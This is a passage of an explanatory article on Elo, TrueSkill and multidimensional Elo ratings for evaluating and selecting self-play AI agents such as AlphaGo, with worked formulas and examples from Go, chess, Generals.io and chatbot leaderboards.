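# Elo, TrueSkill and Nash averaging as measures for selecting AI agents

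## Scoring agents only against other agents

Elo, TrueSkill and Nash averaging score the players of a game from the results of their matches against one another. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, devised the oldest of the three for chess. In 2007, Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel published TrueSkill, which does a similar job using Bayesian statistics. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging, which comes from game theory and was meant for AI systems from the start.

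In AI research, the players are agents, which are programs that observe a situation and choose what to do in it. A developer may have thousands of them, most of them versions of one program. Their ratings appear in papers and on leaderboards. Developers also use the ratings during training to decide which version to keep and which opponents it should practise against.

### When no outside yardstick is left

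A weak agent is easy to measure against humans. The developer of a Go program, for example, can enter it against amateurs, then professionals, and report how far it got. This stops working once the program beats everyone. In March 2016, a version of DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one. In January 2017, a successor, AlphaGo Master, beat the strongest professionals 60–0 in online games. That record shows that AlphaGo Master was much better than its opponents but not how much better, since any stronger program would presumably have scored 60–0 too.

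*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, starting with random moves. The program won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol and 89–11 against AlphaGo Master. The second result is more informative because AlphaGo Master was still good enough to win sometimes. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that it could now learn from the strongest player in the world, AlphaGo itself.

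Agreement with expert play, another human standard, could not have served as the measure instead, because it no longer tracked strength. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

That left a tournament among programs, which gave AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185, AlphaGo Master 4,858, the version that beat Lee Sedol 3,739 and an older version 3,144. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero's rating more than 1,500 points above those of the best human players. By Elo's formula, a gap of 1,500 points means the weaker side wins about one game in 5,600, so no match of practical length between people and the program could check the gap.

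*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero and tested it only against other programs. In chess, it won 28 games against the champion program Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, it won 90 games against the champion program Elmo and lost 8. In Go, it beat a version of DeepMind's own AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, by 60 games to 40. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude more generally that agents trained by self-play to far beyond human level "can only really be evaluated against each other".

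### A race without a stopwatch

A pool is the set of agents whose results against one another determine the ratings. Many of these agents are usually checkpoints, which are versions of an agent saved during training. AlphaGo Zero's training produced one every 1,000 steps. The champion is the agent that a selection rule keeps, copies or releases because it scores highest. Throughout AlphaGo Zero's training, a new checkpoint became the champion, or "best player", if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current champion. Later checkpoints learned from the champion's games against itself.

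A relative rating is a score based only on results against other agents in a pool. Absolute performance is a score that does not depend on which other agents are in the pool, such as points earned on a fixed task. Suppose three runners cover 1,500 metres in 4:00, 4:10 and 4:20 in May, and in 4:30, 4:40 and 4:50 in September. Their times show that all three have slowed by 30 seconds, but they finish in the same order, so a rating based only on who finished ahead of whom does not change.

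Go has no absolute measure of performance like a race time. The nearest substitute is an agent's win rate against a fixed program. Silver and colleagues included older programs such as GnuGo and Pachi in their tournament. But a fixed opponent has the same weakness as the human professionals, because once the agent wins every game, further improvement can't raise its score.

Relative ratings do have the advantage of cancelling out differences in test difficulty. *RoboPhD* (2026) describes a system that improves agents that translate ordinary-language questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each round tests three agents on the same randomly drawn databases. Accuracy commonly swings between 60% and 80% from one draw to another because some databases are harder, but the order of the agents on the same tasks stays stable. However, comparing agents only with one another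 also cancels out any general rise or fall in their ability.

### The win matrix

A rating summarizes the win matrix, a table that gives the probability that each agent beats each of the others. Here is an invented win matrix for three agents in a game without draws. Each entry is the probability that the row agent beats the column agent.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.91 | 0.99 |
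| **B** | 0.09 | – | 0.91 |
| **C** | 0.01 | 0.09 | – |

Converting such probabilities into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, often helps. A beats C with probability 0.99, so A's log-odds are ln(0.99/0.01) = ln 99, or about 4.6. C's log-odds are −4.6. In an even match, both agents have log-odds of zero.

The point of the conversion is that log-odds can add up where probabilities do not. A's log-odds against B are about 2.3, and so are B's against C. Together they make 4.6, which is what A has against C. One can therefore put C at 0 on a line, B at 2.3 and A at 4.6, and recover the whole table from the distances between them. Three numbers, one for each agent, replace the matrix. (A 100–0 record, incidentally, has no finite log-odds, because the calculation divides by zero. Such a record places the winner somewhere far up the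 line and gives no clue as to where.)

The pool in the invented table is transitive, meaning that whenever one agent tends to beat a second and the second tends to beat a third, the first tends to beat the third. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter one, in which every result must be a difference between two ratings. The table also meets the stricter condition, up to rounding, but a pool can have a clear order without meeting it.

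If one result changes so that C beats A with probability 0.99, and the others stay the same, then A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. No arrangement of the three on a line can reproduce this cycle, because each agent would have to be above the one it tends to beat.

Cycles also occur among serious programs. Balduzzi and colleagues examined one in Go between an older program called Zen and two variants of AlphaGo, one using a network that judges positions and the other a network that proposes moves. The position-judging variant won 70% of its games against the move-proposing one, which won every game against Zen, yet Zen won 60% against the position-judging variant. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *AI in Human-computer Gaming*, class every game in their survey as intransitive, from Go and poker to the video game StarCraft, but add that most games have both transitive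 and intransitive parts. A game with cycles can therefore still have a meaningful order of strength.

The main reason not to keep the full matrix of results is its size. AlphaGo Zero's longer training run took 3.1 million steps. Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would give about 3,100 checkpoints, or 4.8 million pairs. At 400 games a pair, filling in the matrix would take about 1.9 billion games, whereas the training run generated 29 million. Developers therefore play a small fraction of the possible matches and estimate the rest. Elo can work from a sparse sample of results, which *Deviation Ratings* (2025) gives as its main advantage.

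### Rock, paper, scissors

Two-player Go, chess and poker are zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a game that is not zero-sum. In Zhang and colleagues' version, two suspects serve two years each if both lie to the police and seven years each if both confess. If only one confesses, that one serves one year and the other serves eight. The total ranges from 4 to 14 years, so both suspects can gain or lose together. Players in a zero-sum game cannot, so a better agent can only mean one that is better at beating others. Self-play also has its clearest record in zero-sum games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, counts two-agent board games as a success for the method and lists how far it extends beyond them among the open questions.

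Selecting agents by their wins requires deciding which opponents they should beat, and rock-paper-scissors is the smallest game in which that question has no good answer. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A player who always plays rock loses every round to paper, and in the same way paper loses to scissors and scissors to rock. A mixed strategy chooses among moves (or among agents) at random with stated probabilities. The mixture that plays each move a third of the time averages zero against rock, because it wins a third of the rounds with paper, loses a third with scissors and draws the rest. It also averages zero against paper and against scissors, so no opponent can beat it on average. Any uneven mixture can be beaten on average. For example, a player who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each loses an average of a quarter of a point per round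 to an opponent who always plays paper.

When both players use the even mixture, they are in a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only its own. The even mixture is safe because it averages zero against any opponent. But it still averages only zero against an opponent who always plays rock, while a player who noticed the habit could win every round.

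The same definitions apply when players choose among whole agents. A player in this larger game picks a checkpoint, or a random mixture of checkpoints, and the win matrix gives the chances of winning. The equilibrium then depends on which agents are in the pool. If the pool has only a rock-player and a paper-player, the equilibrium is to pick the paper-player every time, and the rock-player looks worthless. If a scissors-player joins, the equilibrium becomes an even mixture of all three, and the rock-player is as important as the other two. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that seems dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has yet observed.

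### Predicting, ranking and keeping

People want three different things from a rating, and they often run them together.

One use of ratings is to predict how likely one agent is to beat another. *Deviation Ratings* calls this the main feature of Elo. On the scale that DeepMind used for AlphaGo Zero, a 200-point gap gives the higher-rated agent a 75% chance of winning. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) places Elo in the Bradley-Terry family of statistical models, which turn ratings into win probabilities for pairs. In principle, these predictions are easy to check by playing the match many times and comparing the results with the predicted probability.

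Another is ranking, which means putting the whole pool in order. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two chatbots, uses Elo ratings for this. Only the order matters here, so *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) judges methods by their ranking error, which is how far their order departs from the true one. A method can rank agents well but still predict results badly. For example, a system that gave A a 60% chance against B in the table above, and B a 60% chance against C, would have the order right but the probabilities badly wrong.

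Developers can also use ratings to select which agents survive. *RoboPhD* uses Elo this way to drive "survival-of-the-fittest dynamics" among its agents. Population-based training, in which many agents train at once and altered copies of the strong ones replace the weak, can also select agents by rating.

Two of DeepMind's Go programs show that selecting agents is separate from measuring their progress. For AlphaGo Zero, Elo ratings tracked progress, while direct matches against the champion decided which checkpoint would generate the next training games. In AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues dropped the champion and continually updated a single network, but still used Elo to track its progress.

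Predicting results and ranking agents do not change the agents, so a wrong rating only misleads people about which agent is better, and more games will correct it. A mistake in selection also affects later agents, because the agent that survives becomes their parent and perhaps the opponent they train against. Whatever earned it a high rating will tend to spread, including any trick that works only against the current pool. Elo designed his system to rate chess players, who are not copied or deleted according to their scores. Accurate predictions and a correct ranking therefore do not establish that a measure is suitable for deciding which agents to keep.

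## Elo and TrueSkill: one number for each agent

Elo and TrueSkill both give each agent a single skill rating and predict a match from the difference between the two agents' ratings. TrueSkill also records how uncertain each rating is, and a result changes an uncertain rating more than a certain one.

### Elo's prediction and update

Elo developed his system in 1959, and the world chess federation, FIDE, adopted it in 1970. If agents A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score is

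$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, so in a game without draws the expected score is A's probability of winning. After the match, A's rating becomes

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is A's actual score and $K$ is a constant, often 16 or 32, that limits how far one match can move a rating. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

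Suppose A has a rating of 1600, B has 1400 and $K$ is 32. The exponent is −0.5, and 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, so A's expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.24, or about 7.7 points, so its rating rises to 1607.7 and B's falls to 1392.3. If A loses, its rating falls by 24.3 points. A draw also lowers A's rating, by 8.3 points, because a draw counts as 0.5, which is less than A's expected score of 0.76.

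The 400 in the formula only sets the units, so that a gap of 400 points equals odds of ten to one. The invented agents A, B and C of the previous section, which were 2.3 apart in log-odds, would be about 400 Elo points apart. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master, so its expected score by the formula was 87%. It scored 89% in their match.

*Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) notes that the sum of all Elo ratings never changes, because one side gains exactly as many points as the other loses. If no agents join or leave the pool, the average rating also stays the same, however much the agents improve.

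In Elo's original model, as Herbrich, Minka and Graepel explain in *TrueSkill*, each player's performance in a game follows a bell curve centered on the player's skill, and the higher performance wins. Most versions now use the logistic curve given above, which its supporters say fits chess results better. The two curves give similar predictions for ordinary rating gaps but not for huge ones. If they are set to agree at a gap of 200 points, then at 1,500 points the bell curve gives the weaker side one win in about 16 million games, while the logistic curve gives it one in 5,600.

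### The update as a step on prediction error

Balduzzi and colleagues give a short derivation of the update from the goal of predicting results well.

Write the ratings in log-odds instead of points, as $x_A$ and $x_B$, so that A's probability of winning is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(x_A - x_B)})$. Then charge the prediction a penalty once the result $S$ is known:

$$L = -S \ln p - (1 - S)\ln(1 - p)$$

In the example, the penalty is 0.27 if A wins, as the formula made likely, and 1.43 if A loses. To see how A's rating affects the penalty, differentiate in two stages. The penalty changes with $p$ at the rate $(p - S)/(p(1 - p))$, and $p$ changes with $x_A$ at the rate $p(1 - p)$. Multiplying them cancels the awkward part:

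$$\frac{dL}{dx_A} = p - S$$

Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, reduces a penalty by moving each quantity a small step against the penalty's slope. Here, the step changes $x_A$ to $x_A + \eta(S - p)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. This is Elo's update in different units, with a $K$ of 32 corresponding to a step size of about 0.18.

### Where the ratings settle

Suppose A wins three games out of four against B, and they play nobody else. Their ratings settle when the gap reaches about 191 points, which gives A an expected score of 0.75. At that gap, with $K$ at 32, each win adds 8 points to A's rating and each loss subtracts 24, so three wins cancel one loss.

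Balduzzi and colleagues prove the general version for updates that use the results of many matches at once. Ratings stop moving exactly when each agent's predicted total score equals its actual total score. Only the totals have to match, so predictions for particular pairs can stay wrong indefinitely. The two invented pools below have different win rates but the same totals if every pair plays equally often.

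| | First pool | Second pool | Elo's prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| A beats C | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| B beats C | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| A's total | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B's total | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| C's total | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In both pools, A ends about 108 points above B, and B about 192 above C. Every prediction is off by five percentage points, and more games would not correct it. (With a cycle the errors can be much larger.)

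The ratings also depend on who plays whom. In the first pool, A's lead over B settles at 70 points if A plays only B, but at 235 if A and B both play only C, even though the agents and their true win rates are the same. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, warn that under arbitrary matchmaking Elo can fail to give a consistent order even when the pool is transitive.

Elo ratings don't fully settle when they are updated one match at a time. Raparthy and Patel (2021), in *Evaluation of Multi-Agent Systems*, explain that gradient descent normally shrinks its steps to converge, but that Elo can't do this because the players keep changing. With a constant step, the ratings only reach a neighbourhood of the fixed point, called a "noise ball", and keep moving within it.

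Ratings wander enough to affect selection. A rough calculation, which treats the expected-score curve as a straight line near the fixed point, shows that the gap between the ratings of two equally strong agents has a standard deviation of about 75 points when $K$ is 32 and about 42 when $K$ is 10. A developer who copies the agent with the highest current rating will therefore often be choosing between equals by luck. One remedy is to average each rating over time. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024) proves that such averages come close to the true ratings with high probability. The proof applies to a version of Elo with a cap on ratings and assumes that each player has a true rating that explains the results.

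### Fitting all the results at once

The alternative to updating after every match is to collect all the results first. The Bradley-Terry model gives each agent a fixed strength $w$ and sets the probability that agent i beats agent j at

$$p_{ij} = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}$$

Substituting $w = 10^{R/400}$ turns this into Elo's formula, so the two methods make the same prediction from the same ratings, but they find the ratings differently. A Bradley-Terry fit finds the ratings that make the whole record of results most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the penalty $L$ summed over all matches. At the minimum, each agent's predicted total again equals its actual total. The fit therefore directly computes the kind of point that online Elo fluctuates around.

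Many language-model leaderboards publish "Elo" scores that actually come from a fit of this kind. *SocialGym* (2026), which compares language models by having them play games against one another, uses such a fit partly because the order of the matches doesn't affect the result, and partly because online Elo would not have converged with only six episodes for each pair in each game.

In a plain fit, no finite rating is high enough for an agent that never loses. *SocialGym* adds a penalty that pulls all ratings towards the average, which it sets at 1000. This keeps the ratings finite but pulls them closer together when data are scarce. Ratings for a single game, where each model has 54 to 90 episodes, stay closer to 1000 than the overall ratings, which use 1,012 episodes. A rating near 1000 can therefore mean either that a model is average or that it has too few episodes to tell.

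The choice of method depends mainly on whether the agents change. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a comparison of language models across many languages, notes that a model with fixed weights does not improve or decline between matches, so the order of the matches should not affect its rating. Saved checkpoints are also fixed, so a developer choosing among them has no reason to give the latest results more weight. Online Elo makes sense for an agent that is still learning, and *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends it for evolving agents and active training pipelines.

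Both methods assume that one number per agent explains the results, but in practice it usually doesn't. Tang and colleagues tested this assumption on eight sets of results, from chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, Hearthstone, the board game Renju and the votes of Chatbot Arena. For most sets, they fitted ratings on some of the games and then checked whether adding those ratings as extra information improved predictions for the rest. The ratings shouldn't improve predictions if the Bradley-Terry model is true, but the model failed the test on all eight sets.

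Nevertheless, simple ratings predicted well. Tang and colleagues compared Elo, TrueSkill and a related system, Glicko, with two more flexible methods that can represent cycles. In every dataset except Hearthstone, seven of the eight, the lowest prediction error came from one of the three simple systems, and in four it came from TrueSkill. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that most players in such data have met few of the others, which leaves a flexible method too little to learn from, so a crude one makes smaller errors.

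That should make developers cautious about relying on the result. A pool of human chess players has gaps that nobody can fill, but a developer can run as many games between agents as the budget allows. Hearthstone had only 27 players, with more than 4,600 games each, and is arguably closer to a small pool of agents than chess is. Chatbot Arena had even more games per player and supports the opposite conclusion, but all five methods performed nearly equally there.

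### TrueSkill: a mean and an uncertainty

An Elo rating doesn't show how many games it is based on. Chess organizations therefore treat a rating as provisional until the player has completed a certain number of games, such as 20. Glicko, a rating system by the statistician Mark Glickman, instead stores an uncertainty with each rating. TrueSkill does this too, and also explicitly models draws, teams and games with many players. Microsoft needed all of these for Xbox Live, its online gaming service.

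TrueSkill describes an agent's skill with a bell curve. The mean $\mu$ is the best estimate of the skill, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is the uncertainty in that estimate. As in Elo's original model, an agent's performance in a match varies around its skill, with a standard deviation $\beta$ that is the same for every agent. The agent with the higher performance wins.

On the Xbox scale, a new player starts with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 25/3, and the performance spread $\beta$ is 25/6, or about 4.2. When both players' skills are well known, a gap of 4.2 points gives the better player a 76% chance of winning, the same as a gap of 200 Elo points.

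When a winner and a loser have met and draws are impossible, the update starts from two quantities:

$$c^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_{win}^2 + \sigma_{lose}^2, \qquad t = \frac{\mu_{win} - \mu_{lose}}{c}$$

Here, $c$ is the total uncertainty about the difference between the two performances, and $t$ is the winner's lead before the match in units of $c$. Two correction terms follow, where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the area to the left of a point:

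$$v = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}, \qquad w = v(v + t)$$

The term $v$ is small when the favourite wins and large after an upset. The new means are

$$\mu_{win}' = \mu_{win} + \frac{\sigma_{win}^2}{c}\,v, \qquad \mu_{lose}' = \mu_{lose} - \frac{\sigma_{lose}^2}{c}\,v$$

and each player's variance shrinks, using that player's own $\sigma$:

$$\sigma'^2 = \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{c^2}\,w\right)$$

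Two new players each have a variance of 69.4, and $\beta^2$ is 17.4, so $c^2$ is 173.6 and $c$ is 13.2. Their means are equal, so $t$ is 0, $v$ is 0.798 and $w$ is 0.637. After one game, the winner's mean rises by 69.4/13.2 × 0.798, or 4.2 points, to about 29.2, and the loser's falls by the same amount to about 20.8. Each variance falls by about a quarter, which lowers each player's uncertainty from 8.3 to about 7.2.

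Before the match, the expected difference between the two performances was zero. Knowing who won raises it to 10.5 points in the winner's favour. TrueSkill divides those points according to where the uncertainty lay: 40% to the winner's skill, 40% to the loser's, and 20% to how the two happened to play that day. The curve that describes a player's skill after a win is slightly lopsided. Herbrich and colleagues replace it with a bell curve of the same mean and variance, so that the next match can also start from a bell curve.

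The ratio $\sigma^2/c$ scales rating changes as $K$ does in Elo, but it differs for each player. If a new player beats a veteran with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 1, the new player gains 5.4 points and the veteran loses less than 0.1. The sum of the means can therefore change, unlike the sum of Elo ratings. TrueSkill can add a little variance before each game so that veterans' ratings continue to respond to changes in skill.

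The first test of TrueSkill used games from a trial version of the shooter Halo 2. In one-against-one games, TrueSkill put the two players in the wrong order 32.4% of the time, slightly less often than Elo at 33.2%. TrueSkill seems to have a larger advantage in how quickly ratings settle, but the evidence is weak because it comes from two players picked as examples. Herbrich and colleagues show that in eight-player games, these two top players' TrueSkill ratings settled after about ten games each, while their Elo ratings climbed slowly.

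### Draws and teams

Elo counts a draw as half a win. TrueSkill uses a draw margin $\varepsilon$, measured on the skill scale. A player wins only by outperforming the other by more than $\varepsilon$, and any smaller difference is a draw. The margin is calculated from how often the game ends in a draw. If a fifth of games between equally skilled players are draws, $\varepsilon$ is about 1.5 points on the Xbox scale. After a draw, the two means move towards each other, and both uncertainties shrink.

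Whether a draw is evidence of equal skill depends on the contest. Two chatbots may tie because the question was easy. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) tested leaving ratings unchanged after draws in chatbot comparisons, and TrueSkill's predictions improved by about half a percent on average.

For teams, TrueSkill adds up the performances of each team's members and compares the sums. The update has the same form, with $c^2$ covering everyone in the match, and each player's mean moves in proportion to that player's own variance. If a newcomer and the veteran above win together, the newcomer's mean rises about 69 times as much as the veteran's.

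Adding up performances assumes that no player's contribution depends on who the others are, which is doubtful for any game that needs cooperation. In the Halo 2 data for teams of four, TrueSkill made slightly more errors than Elo (35.2% against 34.9%) and was worse at identifying even matches. Herbrich and colleagues suspect that the additive assumption was the cause, since most of those games were capture-the-flag.

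### The cautious score

Ranking agents with TrueSkill requires combining each agent's mean $\mu$ and uncertainty $\sigma$ into one number. Xbox Live displayed $\mu - 3\sigma$, so a new player started at 25 − 3 × 25/3 = 0. Herbrich and colleagues wanted only players who were highly skilled "with high certainty" at the top of the leaderboards. They call the score a 1% quantile, but on an exact bell curve a player's skill has only about a 0.13% chance of being below it.

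The choice between the mean and the cautious score can change which agent is selected. Suppose a veteran has a mean of 30 and an uncertainty of 1. A newcomer then wins its first three games, each against a well-established agent with a mean of 25. Its mean rises to 33.7, and its uncertainty is still 5.0. The newcomer now ranks ahead of the veteran by mean but behind it by cautious score, with 18.8 to the veteran's 27.

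Three wins are weak evidence, because a newcomer of average skill would win all three games one time in eight. If a training run produces 80 such newcomers, about ten will have this record. A rule that copies the agent with the highest mean would choose any of them over the veteran, even though the veteran is better if its rating is right. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that the top one got there by luck.

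The cautious score has the opposite bias, towards agents that have played many games. Even if the newcomer's mean is accurate, it can't pass the veteran until its uncertainty falls from 5.0 to about 2.2. This bias works against the newest checkpoint, which always has the fewest games but ought to be the best in a healthy training run.

An agent can raise its cautious score by losing. If a new player loses to a veteran with a mean of 40 and an uncertainty of 1, its mean falls by only 1.0 because the loss was expected. Its uncertainty also falls by about 0.7, which adds about 2.0 to the cautious score, so the score rises from 0 to 1.0. A developer can avoid most of this effect by giving every candidate the same number of games before comparing them.

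### A current example: Generals.io

Generals.io is an online strategy game where players build armies on a partly hidden map and try to capture the opponent's general. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for the one-against-one mode and entered a single checkpoint on the public ladder for two months. The site uses OpenSkill, a rating system of the TrueSkill family, and displays each player's mean skill estimate minus three times its uncertainty as "stars". The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings, by between 2.7 and 20.4 stars, and won 82.5% of its 1,147 games.

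Playing more games can raise a player's stars, so the agent's lead could have come partly from how many games it played. Among the ten highest-rated players, the next most active after the agent had played only 403 games. The site does not publish the uncertainties of its ratings, so Straka and colleagues recomputed everyone's ratings from all 173,776 ranked games of the period, with the agent's two accounts merged into one. The agent came first on both the mean and the cautious score, so its rank does not depend on the deduction for uncertainty.

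They also recomputed Elo with three values of $K$. The agent ranked first each time, by 137 to 156 points, but the certainty of that lead depended on $K$. They drew whole days of games at random, with repeats, recalculated the ratings, and counted how often another player rated at least as high as the agent. This happened in 0.3% of the replays when $K$ was 10, 6% when it was 20 and 25% when it was 40. By their estimate, an Elo rating reflects about the last 400/$K$ games, which is 40 games when $K$ is 10 and only ten when it is 40. Over ten games, someone in a field of 14,616 players is quite likely to have a lucky streak. Even when they set $K$ to 20 and included only players with at least 50 games, the strongest rival in 43% of the replays was someone with fewer than 100 games and a good run.

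TrueSkill-type ratings are sensitive to how fast uncertainty grows while a player is away. With no such growth, the recomputed OpenSkill ratings gave the agent a 97.7% to 99.3% chance of being stronger than every player with at least 100 games. Straka and colleagues then let uncertainty grow after two idle days, which was their guess at the site's rule. The agent still came first, but the chance fell to between 65% and 72%. Direct matches, which need no rating model, are the simplest evidence of the agent's strength. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18.

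### A scale without a zero

Elo and TrueSkill both represent skill as one number, which is meaningful only relative to the others in the pool. Adding 300 points to every Elo rating in a pool would not change any prediction, so the choice of zero is arbitrary. Balduzzi and colleagues make the ratings sum to zero, *SocialGym* centres them on 1000, and Straka and colleagues start everyone at 1500. TrueSkill starts every newcomer at 25, but that number is also relative, because it only represents a typical newcomer to that particular pool.

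If one agent is rated 1700 in one pool and another is rated 1500 in a different pool, the ratings don't show which agent is better. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti note that if two groups never play each other, their ratings can't be estimated on one scale. This also applies within a single project. Straka and colleagues compared training methods in several separate tournaments, each with its own Elo fit, and state that the values are "not comparable across figures".

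Common opponents can connect two pools. If the same fixed program is rated 1500 in the first pool and 1300 in the second, adding 200 points to every rating in the second pool aligns the scales. The agent rated 1500 in the second pool is then level with the one rated 1700 in the first. Old programs such as GnuGo can link Go tournaments in this way. But the comparison then depends entirely on the linking program's results. If the agents in one pool are unusually good at beating that program, every rating in that pool will be too high.

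## Cycles of strength that a single number cannot show

Suppose rock, paper and scissors are three agents, and each plays the other two equally often. Each agent wins every game against one opponent and loses every game against the other, so all three finish with the same number of wins. Elo therefore gives them the same rating and predicts an even match for every pair, although the outcome of every match is certain. More games would not improve these predictions, because each agent's predicted number of wins already equals its actual number.

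This is a fair ranking, since none of the three agents is better than the others. But all there is to know about this pool is which agent beats which, and nobody could work that out from the ratings.

### A test on triangles

Elo's formula makes the log-odds between two agents equal to the difference between their ratings. Around any three agents these differences cancel out, because each rating appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If $p_{AB}$ is the probability that A beats B, then

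$$\ln\frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}} + \ln\frac{p_{BC}}{p_{CB}} + \ln\frac{p_{CA}}{p_{AC}} = 0$$

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the reverse also holds. If the sum is zero for every three agents in a pool, some set of Elo ratings reproduces the whole win matrix. One such set gives one agent a rating of zero and every other agent its log-odds of beating that agent. Because the sums are zero, the rating differences also match the log-odds for all the remaining pairs.

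The transitive table in the first section passes the test, since 2.3 + 2.3 − 4.6 is zero. In the altered version, where C beats A with probability 0.99, the sum is 9.2.

The condition can also be stated in terms of matches. If Elo fits and each pair plays one game, the results "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" are exactly as likely as all three results reversed. In the transitive table, each combination has a probability of about 0.8%. In the altered version, one has a probability of 82% and the other less than 0.01%.

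The sum calculated from measured win rates is almost never exactly zero. If three equally strong agents play 100 games per pair, luck alone typically moves the sum about 0.35 above or below zero, so a small departure from zero is not evidence against Elo.

### The part that Elo keeps and the part it loses

Even when a pool fails the test, we can separate what Elo can represent from what it can't. Here are the log-odds for another invented pool, in which A beats B 88% of the time, B beats C 88% of the time and A beats C 73% of the time.

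| | A | B | C | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **C** | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The row averages work as ratings. Their differences make up the transitive part of the matrix, which favors A over B by 1, B over C by 1, and A over C by 2. Subtracting these from the actual log-odds leaves the cyclic part, which favors A over B, B over C, and C over A by 1 each, as in rock-paper-scissors. Every matrix of log-odds splits into these two parts in exactly one way.

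Elo roughly keeps the transitive part. It matches total wins rather than average log-odds, so its result usually differs slightly from the transitive part, but the two agree in this symmetrical example. Its predictions for the three pairs are 73%, 73% and 88%, while the true figures are 88%, 88% and 73%.

If the cyclic part becomes three times as large, the log-odds of A against B and of B against C rise to 4, and C becomes the favourite against A, winning 73% of their games. The row averages are still 1, 0 and −1. So a pool with a clear order and a pool with a cycle can have the same transitive part, and Elo ranks A first and C last in both.

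*Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) counts the independent quantities in the transitive and cyclic parts. A pool of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs, each with its own log-odds. The transitive part accounts for 99 of these quantities and the cyclic part for the other 4,851. These counts show how much room there is for cycles, but not how large the cycles are in a particular game. The paper also proves that Elo ratings still settle around a single point when there are cycles, though that point then always depends on who plays whom.

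### Multidimensional Elo

Giving each agent several skill scores doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose each Go program had one score for openings and another for endgames, and the prediction used a weighted sum of the two. That sum is a single number, so it can represent no more than Elo can.

Balduzzi and colleagues instead combine the scores of the two opponents with each other. In the simplest version of their multidimensional Elo, each agent has an ordinary rating $r$ and two further numbers, $x$ and $y$. The predicted log-odds of agent i against agent j are

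$$r_i - r_j + x_i y_j - y_i x_j$$

Each agent's numbers $x$ and $y$ define an arrow on a flat page. The extra term favours agent i when j's arrow is less than half a turn anticlockwise from i's, and favours j when it is less than half a turn clockwise. Three arrows 120 degrees apart therefore form a cycle. In the pool above, arrows of length about 1.07 reproduce the cyclic part exactly. Larger pools can need more than one arrow per agent.

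Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on eight Go programs: Zen and seven variants of AlphaGo. Zen, the AlphaGo variant that evaluates positions (the value version) and the one that proposes moves (the policy version) form the cycle described in the first section.

| Result | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Policy version beats Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
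| Zen beats value version | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. In the third, it predicts the right favourite but gives Zen a one-in-three chance of beating an opponent it always lost to. Multidimensional Elo predicts the right favourite in all three. Over all eight programs, the distance between the predicted and actual win matrices is 0.85 for Elo and 0.35 for multidimensional Elo.

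Some of that improvement comes from having more numbers to adjust. Eight programs form 28 pairs, and the extended rating uses 24 numbers, three per program, while Elo uses eight. A close fit to 28 known results is therefore weak evidence that the method would predict new ones, but it does show that one arrow per program is enough to describe this cycle.

### A clear order that Elo still gets wrong

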